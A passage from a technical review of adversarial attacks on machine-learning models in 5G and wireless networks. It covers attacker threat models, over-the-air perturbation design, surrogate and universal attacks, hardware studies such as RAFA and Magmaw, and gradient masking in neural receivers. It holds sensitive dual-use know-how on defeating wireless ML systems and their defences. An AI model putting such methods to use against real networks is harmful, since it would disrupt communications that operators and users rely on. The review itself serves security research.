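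An attacker can use gradients to find a record that is more likely to evade detection, but still has to find packets that would produce it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), it rules out the direct use of gradient methods in most cases. The paper also criticises existing problem-space attacks on intrusion detectors for not checking that the altered traffic still does its malicious work. Without that check, traffic that evades detection may no longer be harmful.

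Such attacks are not always impractical, though. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* also describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that alters only outgoing packets, as they are sent. A filter predicts the flow's features, and a reinforcement-learning agent chooses among permitted changes. At least 64.2% of the altered traffic evaded most of the classifiers tested. Attacks of this type don't query the target, but the attacker has to train them on data that resemble the victim's traffic.

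### Five kinds of attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues compare attackers by what they know and whether they see the model's output. The table adds to their comparison the break-in each attacker would need in a 5G network.

| Attacker | Knows | Sees and controls | Break-in presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model and all its features | Can compute the best perturbation and check the output | The component that runs the model, such as the base station's central unit or the NWDAF |
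| Grey-box | Some features or parameters | Can query the model, with some idea of what to try | A place inside the network where the output is visible |
| Black-box | Nothing about the model's internals | Can query the model and see its outputs | The same |
| No-box | The training data and the features | Can train a replica, but has no contact with the real model | The operator's stored data |
| Myopic | Some of the features | Controls only their own devices and sees no output | None, since a subscription is enough |

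According to Zolotukhin and colleagues, a white-box attacker would first have to eavesdrop on internal links or insert themselves between two components, and the standards include defences against both.

Researchers don't use the term "black-box" consistently. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) gives a black-box attacker access to the model and its output. The black-box attacker in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning* can't query the target at all, but knows the communication settings and the type of radio channel. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) defines a black-box attacker as someone with no knowledge of the system, then tests only white-box attacks because they are more effective. That is a sensible way to test a defence, but the results show little about what an outsider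 could do.

### The myopic attacker

Apruzzese and colleagues define the myopic attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The attacker wants to harm the companies that run the network by misleading a model $M$ that a network function relies on. The attacker knows some of the features $M$ uses, perhaps from technical reports or scientific papers, but doesn't know the model, the network function or the training data.

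Their capability is limited to their own devices. They can use an app differently, modify its software or tamper with the device's operating system or hardware. Once the network has received the data, the attacker can't touch them. In simpler notation than the paper's, let $F$ be all the features, $K$ the ones the attacker knows about, $C$ the ones they can deliberately change, and $A$ the ones that actually change. Then

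$$C \subseteq K \subseteq F, \qquad C \subseteq A \subseteq F.$$

$A$ can include features that the attacker has never heard of, as with the byte rate in the flow record.

The attacker guesses which change is likely to affect $C$ and makes it, without finding out what the model did. This can work because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a real attacker doesn't need the smallest possible perturbation, only one that is within their means to make. The attacker can also connect more devices at little cost. In case studies on six public datasets, guessing worked against five models and failed against the sixth.

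Part of the argument depends on contracts. The researchers expected 5G operators to promise individual customers a specific quality of service and to pay penalties when they fell short. An attacker could then cause the operator financial damage by degrading their own connection and complaining to the regulator. This attack is a weaker threat where customers have no such guarantee.

The definition also does not clearly separate adversarial examples from false reports. If a phone reports a false position and the model allocates the right power for that position, the model has worked correctly, and a conventional formula would have been vulnerable too.

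### Is a black-box attack realistic?

Zolotukhin and colleagues call black-box attacks more realistic than white-box ones because an attacker can carry them out with ordinary user devices. But in the same introduction, they define a black-box attacker as someone who sees the labels the model returns, and they say that someone outside a mobile network can't see those labels. They therefore consider a universal perturbation the outsider's "best chance".

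Earlier that year, Apruzzese and colleagues had argued instead that an attacker can't easily get feedback on the model's output without access to the system that runs the model, unless the attacker owns every device on the network. A network function $N$ combines the model's output $M(F_x)$ with other information $I$, such as the behaviour of other users, and the attacker sees at most some effect of $N(M+I)$. To use that effect as feedback, the attacker must be certain that it corresponds exactly to $M(F_x)$. For example, a video may slow down because the model moved the phone to a worse slice, or because the cell is busy.

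An attacker doesn't need to be certain of the model's output after one test, because they can repeat it. Suppose the visible effect matches the model's output 60% of the time, and whatever causes the mismatches varies independently between attempts. A majority vote over about 65 attempts then gives the right answer 95% of the time. The main difficulty is the number of queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would now need about 65,000, while the network's load and the radio channel keep changing.

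For some functions, an attacker can learn almost as much from the effect of a model's output as from the output itself. If an intrusion detector blocks everything it considers malicious, attackers can learn its verdict by checking whether their own traffic arrives. Zolotukhin and colleagues rely on this assumption. If the detector only alerts an operator, the attacker learns nothing. A black-box attack is therefore plausible where each verdict promptly and visibly affects the attacker's own connection, but much less plausible for a channel estimate that never leaves the receiver.

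### Inferring the output from its effects

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches other people's connections instead. As in the scheduling attack in the survey's table, a base station may use a radar band only when a neural network judges the channel free. The attacker measures the power in the band and listens for the acknowledgement that a phone sends when it receives data, which reveals that the neural network had judged the channel free. The attacker's surrogate model trained on 500 samples. On another 500, it correctly predicted every acknowledgement but was wrong in 4.8% of the cases without one.

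The set-up favoured the attacker. The decision to transmit followed directly from the model's output, so there was hardly any $I$ to complicate the attack. The attacker was 1,010 metres from the radar and the base station 1,000 metres, a difference that changes the received power by less than 0.1 dB in free space. This almost removes the problem of the attacker and the base station receiving different inputs. The attacker also used the surrogate only to decide when to jam, not to design a perturbation.

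In a second simulation, the attacker imitated an authorised phone and, by watching which devices started to communicate, could learn whether a signal had been accepted. The fake signals passed 60.6% of the time when the genuine signal had half the noise's power, and 90% when it had twice the noise's power. But the base station's classifier had learned only to distinguish a phone's signal from random noise, which is far easier than distinguishing one phone from another. Sagduyu and colleagues also propose a defence in which the base station occasionally gives a deliberately wrong answer when its classifier is most confident. This makes the attacker's inference harder, but the base station sometimes turns away a legitimate phone.

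### Training a surrogate somewhere else

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar shared channel, with fading and obstacles, but placed the attacker farther from the target. They kept that distance fixed while moving the attacker away from the source of the signal that both were observing, and the attack's peak success fell. The attacker's position mattered more than its guess about the target model's design, since giving the surrogate a different architecture made almost no difference.

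Most of these tests still assumed that the attacker knew the target's exact input. When the attacker used their own received signal instead, the attack was less successful overall, and raising the power reduced its success further. Even then, Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew $H_3$, the channel to the target. An attacker who trains a surrogate on observed behaviour therefore needs a good vantage point, labels inferred from visible effects and an estimate of a channel that they can't easily measure.

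Even a universal perturbation has to be computed on some model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) presents its universal perturbation as suitable for attackers who don't know the target model, yet the algorithm keeps adjusting the perturbation until a surrogate makes mistakes. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning* trains several substitute models and searches for perturbations that work against all of them, so the attack depends less on any one substitute. To build the substitutes, the attacker has to know how many bits each message carries, how many transmissions it takes, and what kind of channel it crosses. Some of this would be public in a standardised network. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) also introduces a universal attack for someone with limited information,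 but its results show that attackers need to account for the channel when they design a perturbation.

The best measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's training data or labels comes from image recognition. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most published attacks that use a surrogate model trained it on the same data as the target, or at least used the same labels. They collected about two million of their own images, trained surrogates on a small part of them, and attacked models trained on the standard ImageNet collection. With three or four surrogates that covered about 25 classes, the targets' accuracy dropped by 54% to 58%. When the surrogates shared the targets' data and all 1,000 classes, it dropped by 58% to 72%.

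Transfer attacks can therefore work without shared data, at least for images. But Jalwana and colleagues could download labelled pictures from the internet, whereas an outsider has no comparable source for an operator's internal decisions. Another of their results bears on the "best chance" argument. Against substitutes that distinguished only two classes, they trained one generator to produce a single fixed perturbation and another to produce many. With the better of two designs, the fixed perturbation reduced the target's accuracy by 14%, and the varied ones by 21%. They suspect that a single pattern fits the substitutes too closely. If radio models behave the same way, an outsider would do better to prepare many universal perturbations than to rely on one.

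### Insiders

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the stronger attackers could exist, either as insiders or after a long and expensive intrusion. Gajjar and colleagues study one such attacker, a malicious application that the operator has allowed onto an O-RAN controller. The application can read the target model's input data and use it to train a clone. The attack counts as black-box because the application has no access to the model's internals, but the attacker must first get the application approved and installed.

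An insider can see what an outside attacker can't, but may have little reason to use an adversarial example. An engineer who can change a base station's power settings doesn't need to trick a model into changing them. The attack makes more sense for someone with partial access, such as control of an application that is allowed to write measurements but not issue commands, or for someone who wants the damage to look like an ordinary prediction error.

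## Can a crafted radio signal survive the path to the receiver?

An attacker's perturbation reaches the receiver through a channel of its own. For a single sample, the earlier equation for the received signal becomes

$$r = h_s x + h_a \delta + n,$$

where $x$, $\delta$ and $n$ are the legitimate signal, the perturbation and noise, as before, and $h_s$ and $h_a$ are the channels from the legitimate transmitter and from the attacker. Each channel is now a single complex number, whose size gives the weakening and whose angle gives the phase shift. The same equation holds for each of the narrow frequencies in an OFDM signal. Gradient methods tell the attacker what $h_a\delta$ should be, but the attacker controls only $\delta$.

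### What the path does to a perturbation

Received power falls roughly as $d^{-\gamma}$, where $d$ is distance and the path-loss exponent $\gamma$ is 2 in free space and usually higher in a city. Doubling the distance lowers received power by $10\gamma\log_{10}2$ decibels, or about 10.5 dB at an exponent of 3.5. At that exponent, an attacker who wants a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −20 dB at a base station needs a hundredth of the phone's transmit power at the same distance as the phone, about a ninth at twice the distance, and about 1.3 times the phone's power at four times the distance. Path loss therefore limits where the attacker can stand but seldom rules the attack out. It can even help an attack on a phone's receiver, since an attacker ten times closer to the phone than the base station is gains 35 dB over the base station.

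Fading is less predictable. Walls and vehicles reflect the signal, and the copies reinforce or cancel one another at the receiver. In Rayleigh fading, the usual model when no direct path dominates, the received power is more than 10 dB below its average about 10% of the time. Different frequencies also fade by different amounts, which changes the perturbation's shape.

Phase matters more than either. If the perturbation arrives with a phase error $\theta$, its component in the intended direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A 60-degree error halves that component, and a 90-degree error removes it. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so misjudging the path length by 2.1 cm causes a 90-degree error. Two oscillators that differ by 350 Hz (0.1 parts per million) drift 90 degrees apart in 0.7 milliseconds.

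In the four-input classifier described earlier, a phase error of half a cycle made the model more confident in the right answer. Smaller errors can also defeat the attack. If the four inputs are treated as two I/Q pairs, a 90-degree error changes the perturbation to each pair from $(-0.1, +0.1)$ to $(-0.1, -0.1)$. The contributions then cancel, and the score stays at $+0.3$. For any phase error $\theta$ the score is $0.3 - 0.6\cos\theta$, so the attack works only within 60 degrees of the right phase, which is a third of all phases. More power widens that range, but never beyond half of all phases, because past 90 degrees the perturbation raises the score instead of lowering it.

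The same limit applies to any fixed perturbation against any linear classifier. Deep networks aren't linear, so a perturbation may work on them at more phases. An attacker who transmits continuously while the phase drifts also doesn't need to succeed every time, since spoiling a third of the received blocks would do serious damage.

Timing errors add to the problem. At 7.68 million samples per second, one sample lasts 130 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels about 39 metres. An OFDM receiver separates each block of samples into 512 frequencies spaced 15 kHz apart. If the attacker repeats the perturbation continuously, a delay $\Delta t$ multiplies its component at frequency $f$ by $e^{-j2\pi f\Delta t}$. A one-sample delay shifts the phases of neighbouring frequencies by only 0.7 degrees relative to each other, but shifts those of frequencies 128 steps apart by 90 degrees, so one part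 of the perturbation can arrive correctly while another has no effect.

A transmitter that alters its own signal avoids most of these problems, because the signal and perturbation share one channel and the receiver gets $h_s(x+\delta)+n$. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), the transmitter perturbs its own signal as a defense, so that an eavesdropper misreads the modulation while the intended receiver still decodes the data. An attacker who controls only their own phone has the same advantage over one who uses a separate transmitter to interfere with someone else's signal.

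### Modulation classifiers and the value of the channel

Attacks on radio models began with modulation recognition. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) credits Meysam Sadeghi and Erik Larsson with the first such attack, which included a universal perturbation. They added the perturbation at the receiver, as if the channel left it unchanged ($h_a = 1$). *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) said it was unclear whether such examples would still work over the air.

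In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier ...* (2020), Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulated an attack on the same convolutional network that Sadeghi and Larsson had attacked. They sent the perturbation through a channel with Rayleigh fading, path loss and shadowing (random weakening caused by obstacles). The RadioML signals were 10 dB stronger than the noise, the path-loss exponent was 2.7, and the attacker was at ten times the path-loss model's reference distance.

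The older attack, which ignored the channel, left accuracy close to its normal level when the perturbation was weak. Accuracy fell significantly once the attacker knew the channel and compensated for it. The obvious method of compensating is to divide the desired perturbation by the channel $h_a$, so that the channel restores its shape, but this uses most of the power where the channel is weakest.

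Suppose a linear model gives two frequencies equal weight, and the channel passes one at full amplitude and the other at a tenth. With one unit of power, division delivers an amplitude of about 0.1 on each, for a total push of 0.2. Multiplying by the complex conjugate of $h_a$ corrects the phase and puts the power where the channel is strong, which delivers a total push of 1.0 for the same power. This method also clearly beat division in the simulations. When the attacker accepted any wrong label instead of aiming for a particular one, it did best at most power levels.

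Kim and colleagues then reduced the attacker's knowledge step by step. The table combines their results with those of *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, the extended journal version.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker designs the perturbation | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact input, but no account of the channel | Gradient alone | Little effect at low power |
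| Model, exact input and exact channel | Gradient adjusted for the channel | The strongest attacks |
| Model, exact channel and 40 signals collected earlier | One universal perturbation | Better than every other attack with limited information |
| Model and exact input, but only the statistics of the channel | One perturbation that summarises those for many simulated channels | Weaker than a universal perturbation with the exact channel |
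| Channel statistics and a surrogate with the target's architecture | Universal perturbation | About the same as with the real model and channel statistics |
| Channel statistics and a surrogate with one extra hidden layer | Universal perturbation | At high power, about as weak as ignoring the channel |

An attacker therefore gained more from knowing the channel than from knowing the signal. The result in the last row, which is closest to an outsider's position, is discouraging for the attacker. It also conflicts with the same group's study of surrogate models on a shared channel, where a different architecture made almost no difference. How well a perturbation transfers seems to depend on the task and the model, so neither result establishes how an operator's proprietary receiver would behave. All of these simulations also assume that the perturbation arrives synchronized with the legitimate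 signal.

The channel also limits which receivers a perturbation can fool. In a simulation with two receivers, a perturbation designed for the first had no effect on the second. To fool both at once, the attacker had to design a single perturbation using the gradients and channels of both. An attacker who wants to disturb every phone in a cell would therefore have to know or guess the channel to each phone.

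The group later studied an attacker with several antennas. Extra antennas help against fading. If the paths from two antennas fade independently, both are more than 10 dB below average only 0.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a single path. The attacker can send each part of the perturbation over whichever path is strongest, but only if it knows the channel from every antenna.

The journal version uses randomised smoothing as its defence. The designer adds copies of each training signal with Gaussian noise, and doesn't need to know anything about the attack. With a small amount of noise, the classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation power tested, partly because the network had more parameters than training signals and benefited from the extra data. The noise levels that helped most against weak perturbations helped less against strong ones.

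The receiver can also apply smoothing during operation by classifying 20 noisy copies of each received signal and accepting the majority label only if the vote is decisive. In one example, an attacker had disguised a 64-point modulation as another scheme, and the classifier labeled all 20 copies correctly. In another, it labeled only 14 correctly, too few for 95% confidence, so it gave no answer. Withholding a label is acceptable for a monitoring system but awkward for a receiver that has to decode the signal immediately.

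### Perturbations that need no phase alignment

An attacker who can't control the phase at which a perturbation reaches the receiver can look for one that works at many phases. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to produce such perturbations from random numbers. During training, they shifted each perturbation's phase by a random angle before adding it to the signal, and adjusted the network to increase the target's errors. The attacker doesn't need to know the current signal or synchronise phase with it. But the simulation left out fading of the perturbation and timing errors, so the method solves only part of the problem.

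The attacks targeted an autoencoder, a modulation classifier and a neural OFDM receiver. Without any defence, the generator was no better than a single universal perturbation against the modulation classifier and only slightly better against the OFDM receiver. Its advantage appeared mainly when the receiver used a defence.

The receiver can use the pilots to estimate the perturbation. It subtracts the expected pilot from the received signal, which leaves the perturbation and noise. Averaging 10,000 of these remainders reduces the noise a hundredfold, and the receiver can then subtract the estimated perturbation from later signals. This defense removed almost all of the effect of a single fixed perturbation, with modulation accuracy at 67% under attack and 69% without an attack. When the attacker used the generator, a defender who knew its structure but not its trained parameters subtracted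 the wrong pattern, and accuracy fell to 23%.

A real receiver can average a fixed perturbation only if it arrives with the same phase each time or the receiver can realign the copies, so even this simple defence is harder against an unsynchronised attacker. However, a generator does not automatically produce varied perturbations. The outputs of Bahramali and colleagues' first version were so alike that averaging pilots still worked, so they had to reward the generator for producing dissimilar ones.

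They also tried adversarial training, in which the designer trains the target on perturbed signals. A single perturbation then had little effect on the autoencoder, but the generator still raised its block error rate by four orders of magnitude. However, the perturbation was far from subtle, with a quarter of the signal's power.

To make the perturbations harder to spot, the researchers trained the generator against a detector meant to distinguish them from natural Gaussian noise. The detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, and the attack became slightly weaker. Lowering the score to 0.53 made the attack much weaker, though it still caused significant errors.

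### Misleading a spectrum sensor

Some attacks don't depend on the signal arriving with the right phase. Sagduyu and colleagues simulated an attacker that learns when a base station will use a shared radar band by observing its behaviour. The attacker can then transmit while the sensor is listening. The added energy makes the neural network misclassify a free channel as occupied, so the base station stays silent. The attacker has to transmit during the sensing period but doesn't have to align individual samples, estimate the phase of $h_a$ or design a waveform.

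The attacker can instead jam the data that follow, but attacking the sensor uses less energy and is harder to notice because the sensing period is shorter. The simulation showed a significant loss of 5G throughput. If the attacker spoils 40% of the periods in which the channel is free, the base station loses about 40% of its transmissions on that channel. The base station can still use its other frequencies, and the system that manages the band can move it to another channel.

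This is an adversarial example only in a broad sense. The attacker deliberately alters the model's input to cause a wrong output, but does so with ordinary interference that would also fool a simple energy detector. If the defender uses the defence mentioned earlier, deliberately making a few wrong decisions to mislead the attacker's surrogate, each false "occupied" reduces throughput somewhat and each false "free" risks interfering with the radar.

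### Tests with real transmitters

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, built RAFA, which they describe as the first hardware attack platform of its kind. The attacker had a software-defined radio, which can transmit an arbitrary waveform, and a receiver that shared the radio's single antenna. A four-antenna Asus Wi-Fi router stood in for the base station, operating at 5 GHz in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory. A second software-defined radio acted as the client and sent Wi-Fi packets from 16 positions.

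The over-the-air attack targeted FIRE, a model designed for cellular networks that use different frequencies for uplink and downlink. FIRE predicts the downlink channel from the uplink signal, so the phone doesn't have to report it, and the base station uses the prediction to steer its transmissions. The model would be useful in 5G, but the test did not use 5G equipment.

*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023; presented at a security conference in 2025) is the second hardware study. It tested attacks on pairs of software radios at 2.4 GHz in a room of 10 by 8 metres. The radios used a signal structure like Wi-Fi's, and neural networks at both ends coded images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols. Like the autoencoders in earlier studies, this design is a candidate for later networks and not part of current 5G.

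The two studies deal with the path in different ways.

| Obstacle | RAFA | Magmaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown legitimate signal | Attacks a known preamble, with one perturbation trained on many recorded channels | Trains on four types of data and several modulation schemes and coding rates |
| Attacker's channel | Estimates it from the router's own transmissions | Trains on 2,000 channels measured between attacker and receiver |
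| Phase | Trains on random phase shifts | Does the same |
| Timing | Repeats the perturbation and trains on random delays | Makes it long enough for any signal and trains on random delays |
| Unknown model | Knows the model in the over-the-air test | Uses surrogates with different architectures |

The signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predicted channel measures how closely the prediction matches the real channel. RAFA lowered this ratio by about 4.1 dB from a normal median of 17.8 dB, and Liu and colleagues calculated that this would cut the data rate by 27%. The perturbation had 4.7% of the client's signal power (about −13 dB). A universal perturbation trained without accounting for the path's effects did about half as much damage, roughly as much as random noise.

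Removing one part of RAFA at a time showed that the main obstacle depended on the model under attack. Without an estimate of the attacker's channel, the attack reduced FIRE's accuracy by 59.5% less. Without training for phase and timing errors, it did only 7.5% less damage, probably because FIRE already corrects such offsets in its own input. That training mattered more than the channel estimate against DLoc, a Wi-Fi positioning model that combines signals from four routers. Leaving it out reduced the damage by 73.4%, because a single delay can't suit all four routers at once.

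Liu and colleagues simulated their attack on DLoc from recorded channels rather than transmitting it over the air. It added 0.71 metres to a normal median error of 1.04 metres, using about half the power of the legitimate signal. They also simulated their black-box attack on FIRE from recordings. It did almost as much damage as the white-box version, but the attacker had trained the surrogate model on data from the same laboratory, which an outsider might not be able to get.

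In another simulation, an attack that used the model's exact input lowered FIRE's signal-to-noise ratio by 11.0 dB. A universal attack, which doesn't require seeing the input, lowered it by 7.8 dB with the same limit on the perturbation, so an attacker who can't see the input keeps most of the effect.

RAFA is hard to transfer to a mobile network, partly because it is slow. In the test, computing a perturbation for one channel took 13 seconds on average, which was acceptable because the router and attacker were stationary. But at 5 GHz, a 1.5 cm change in path length shifts the phase by 90 degrees, and someone walking covers that distance in about a hundredth of a second. Faster computers would help, as would preparing a set of perturbations in advance.

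The second difficulty is more fundamental. A Wi-Fi router sends and receives on the same frequency, so the channel from router to attacker is nearly the same as the channel back, and the attacker can learn $h_a$ by overhearing the router. But the cellular networks that need FIRE send and receive on separate frequencies, so a base station's transmissions don't directly reveal the channel on the frequency where it listens. The attacker would have to solve the same prediction problem as FIRE. Overhearing does work in 5G networks that use one frequency for both directions, but base stations in those networks have little need for FIRE. Siebel School's *CS Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities in AI-powered Wireless Networks*, a university news article, extends the finding to 4G and 5G without mentioning this difficulty.

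Adversarial training gave FIRE some protection. In the defence test, RAFA reduced the original model's average signal-to-noise ratio from 17.8 to 10.2 dB, while the retrained model averaged 14.1 dB under attack, recovering about half the loss. Training took about 125 minutes instead of 5. The extra two hours matter little for a model trained once, but they matter more for an operator who has to retrain at every site.

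Magmaw requires less knowledge of the current channel and the victim's model. At perturbation-to-signal ratios between −20 and −10 dB, it reduced the quality of received images by up to 8.0 dB and of video by an average of 8.3 dB. Video quality fell more because the decoder builds each frame from earlier ones, so errors carry forward. In one text example, "Due to their geographical location" arrived as "Due also their learning minister". When another neural network classified the received video or sound, the attack caused it to give the wrong label 81.6% of the time on average.

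Chang and colleagues also tested a perturbation trained for random phase and timing but not for different data types and modulation schemes. Magmaw reduced image quality by up to 4.9 dB more than this perturbation did. An attacker who solves synchronisation therefore still has to handle changes in the transmitter's data type and modulation scheme. Blocking the transmitter's direct path to the receiver made less difference, and Magmaw worked nearly as well with an obstacle in the way.

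Before training, the researchers moved the antenna around and recorded 2,000 examples of the channel from attacker to receiver. The attacker didn't need to know the exact channel at the moment of the attack, but had the advantage of knowing what channels in that room were like. This doesn't establish whether a generator trained on one street would work on the next, a problem that would arise constantly with a moving phone.

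Most of the defences failed. Adversarial training did not protect the receivers and made them worse at handling ordinary signals. Subtracting an estimated perturbation did further harm, as in Bahramali and colleagues' simulations. A detector told perturbed signals from clean ones only slightly better than chance, even after further training on attacked signals. Without the part of Magmaw's training that hides the perturbation, the detector caught about 75% of the perturbed signals.

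A defender could cancel the attack completely by subtracting the perturbation from the received signal, but only if the defender knew everything, including the generator's trained parameters, the attacker's channel and the exact timing. Without the timing and frequency offsets, subtraction reduced the attack's effect by at most 21%. The receiver then has the same alignment problem the attacker had, because a correction with the wrong phase or delay does not cancel the perturbation.

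## Does a crafted signal do more harm than ordinary jamming?

An attacker who can deliver a perturbation to a receiver could use the same transmitter and frequency to send random noise, which requires no model, gradients or knowledge of the channel. Adversarial examples therefore make the radio link less safe only if they do more damage than noise of equal power, or the same damage with less power.

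Researchers usually compare crafted signals with Gaussian noise because of a theoretical result. According to *On the Capacity of Rate-Adaptive Packetized Wireless Communication Links under Jamming* (2012), if the background noise on a channel is Gaussian, a jammer with a fixed power budget reduces capacity most by adding more Gaussian noise, spread evenly across the band. But capacity is a limit on what the best possible code could achieve. Real links use simple constellations, pilots and codes of limited length, and other waveforms can do more harm to those, so a crafted signal should at least do more harm than Gaussian noise.

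Noise needs a lot of power to stop a 5G connection. Michaelides, Lula and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming*, cite a measurement in a commercial network where service became intolerable once the jamming was about 5 dB stronger than the signal. In their own simulation, twelve weak jammers caused about 45% packet loss on 20 MHz channels, 20% on 50 MHz channels and none on 400 MHz millimetre-wave channels, partly because a jammer must spread its power over the whole band. They still consider broadband noise a far more likely attack than targeted jamming, because it takes less effort.

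### Two neural receivers

Neural receivers are attractive because they decode well. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) reports a comparison in which a neural receiver came much closer than a conventional one to the error rate possible with perfect knowledge of the channel. The paper also calls robustness a key unsettled issue, since conditions in use may differ from those in training. In October 2026, Aakash Saini, Jafar Aco Mohammadi and Wolfgang Gerstacker examined the effect of conditions chosen by an attacker.

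*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* simulates a 5G phone with one antenna sending data to a base station with two, at 3.5 GHz. The signal fills a grid of 14 OFDM symbols (successive time intervals) by 128 frequencies. The base station therefore receives 14 × 128 × 2 = 3,584 complex values, and the attacker may perturb all of them. The paper tests two neural receivers. The Sionna NeuralReceiver has about 4.86 million trainable parameters. A reduced version of DeepRx has 0.64 million and also takes a conventional channel estimate as input. Both pass their results to an ordinary decoder for the low-density parity-check (LDPC) code that protects 5G data.

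The attacker's power budget is

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 \leq 3584 \times 10^{\text{PSR}/10},$$

where PSR is the perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels and the signal has an average power of 1 per value. At −20 dB the squared norm can be at most 3,584 × 0.01, or about 35.8, which gives each value a typical perturbation a tenth as large as the signal. At −12 dB, the lowest level in the study's table of results, the limit is about 226.

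The team first tried the one-step fast gradient method and 100 steps of projected gradient descent, both meant to increase errors in the decoder's final output. Neither did significantly better than Gaussian noise. At −8 dB and below, all three left the block error rate (the share of data blocks that the receiver fails to decode) at its normal level. Above that, the error rate rose similarly for all three, until nearly every block failed at 0 dB. A hundred steps of optimisation should beat one, so the gradients were probably useless and the result is less reassuring than it looks.

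### Where the gradient disappears

For each coded bit, the neural receiver outputs a log-likelihood ratio. Its sign gives the more likely value of the bit, and its size gives the receiver's confidence. The decoder then makes ten passes over these numbers, using the code's parity rules to correct doubtful bits with the help of confident ones. At each parity check it combines two messages $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ by

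$$\ell_a \boxplus \ell_b = 2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(\ell_a/2)\,\tanh(\ell_b/2)\big).$$

The tanh function is almost flat for large inputs. Combining messages of 10 and 2 gives 1.9997. If a perturbation lowers the 10 to 9, the result is 1.9991, so less than a thousandth of the change gets through. A gradient method works backwards through the same calculation, so the flat region shrinks the gradient at pass after pass.

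Saini and colleagues found that with NeuralReceiver, the gradient for the error after the first pass had a norm of about $10^{-3}$. By the fifth pass, the norm had fallen to about $10^{-7}$, the same as for the final output. With DeepRx, it fell to about $10^{-9}$ by the fourth pass. Projected gradient descent rescales each gradient before taking a step, so a tiny gradient doesn't mean a tiny step. But when gradients are this small, rounding errors probably determine much of their direction.

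The researchers attribute the vanishing gradient to the decoder, since two very different receivers showed the same pattern. The cross-entropy loss they used may also contribute, because its slope for a correctly decoded bit is about $e^{-|\ell|}$, or $10^{-7}$ at a confidence of 16. Their measurements don't separate this effect from the flattening inside the decoder, but in either case the gradient vanishes because the decoder's confidence is so high.

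The general problem, called gradient masking, is that a model looks robust because the attack can't find a useful direction in which to change the input, although one exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking that an attacker could circumvent. A manufacturer that tested a neural receiver only with standard attacks could wrongly conclude that a crafted signal did no more harm than noise.

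### Getting around the decoder

Saini and colleagues tried two other loss functions. One adds up the errors after all ten passes, so the gradient from the early passes survives. The other leaves out the decoder and scores the receiver's output directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\{0,\; 2 - s_j \ell_j\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of coded bits (2,784), $\ell_j$ is the log-likelihood ratio for bit $j$, and $s_j$ is the correct sign of that ratio, $+1$ or $-1$. A bit that the receiver gets right with a confidence of 5 adds nothing to the sum, one that it gets right with a confidence of 1.5 adds 0.5, and one that it gets wrong with a confidence of 1 adds 3. The attack therefore targets bits that the receiver already gets wrong or gets right with low confidence. The gradient of this loss was about $10^{-3}$ for both receivers.

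Perturbations designed with either loss made almost every block fail on the channels they were designed for, at every power level tested. The team then applied them unchanged to new channels from the same statistical model.

| Receiver | Loss function | Blocks lost at −12 dB | Blocks lost at −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Sum over decoder passes | 0.014% | 77% |
| NeuralReceiver | Before the decoder | 23% | 76% |
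| DeepRx | Sum over decoder passes | 0.0014% | 54% |
| DeepRx | Before the decoder | 3.0% | 72% |

At low power, the perturbations designed with a loss computed after the decoder overfitted to their original channels. Those designed with a loss computed before the decoder transferred much better to other channels, and at −8 dB they still caused errors in 63% of blocks on NeuralReceiver and 29% on DeepRx. Overall, the new loss functions raised the block error rate by one to four orders of magnitude over the standard attack.

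Such ratios overstate the advantage, because block error rates climb steeply once a decoder starts to fail. The difference in power is easier to interpret. To make half the blocks fail on NeuralReceiver, the most effective crafted perturbation needed about −10 dB and Gaussian noise about −1.5 dB, a gap of 8.5 dB, or a factor of seven in power. With the path-loss exponent of 3.5 used earlier, someone jamming with noise could make up the difference by moving from 100 metres away to 57 metres. The lower power matters most to an attacker who wants to stay hidden or has to run on a small battery.

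Even this advantage assumes that the attacker knows the receiver's trained parameters and has perfect timing and frequency synchronisation. It also assumes that the perturbation appears directly at the base station's antennas, so this isn't a realisable over-the-air attack. An attacker with one antenna couldn't produce most of these perturbations, because both of the base station's antennas would receive the same transmission through different channels. The attacker could freely choose only 1,792 of the perturbation's 3,584 values, and the rest would follow from them.

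### Learned transmitters and receivers

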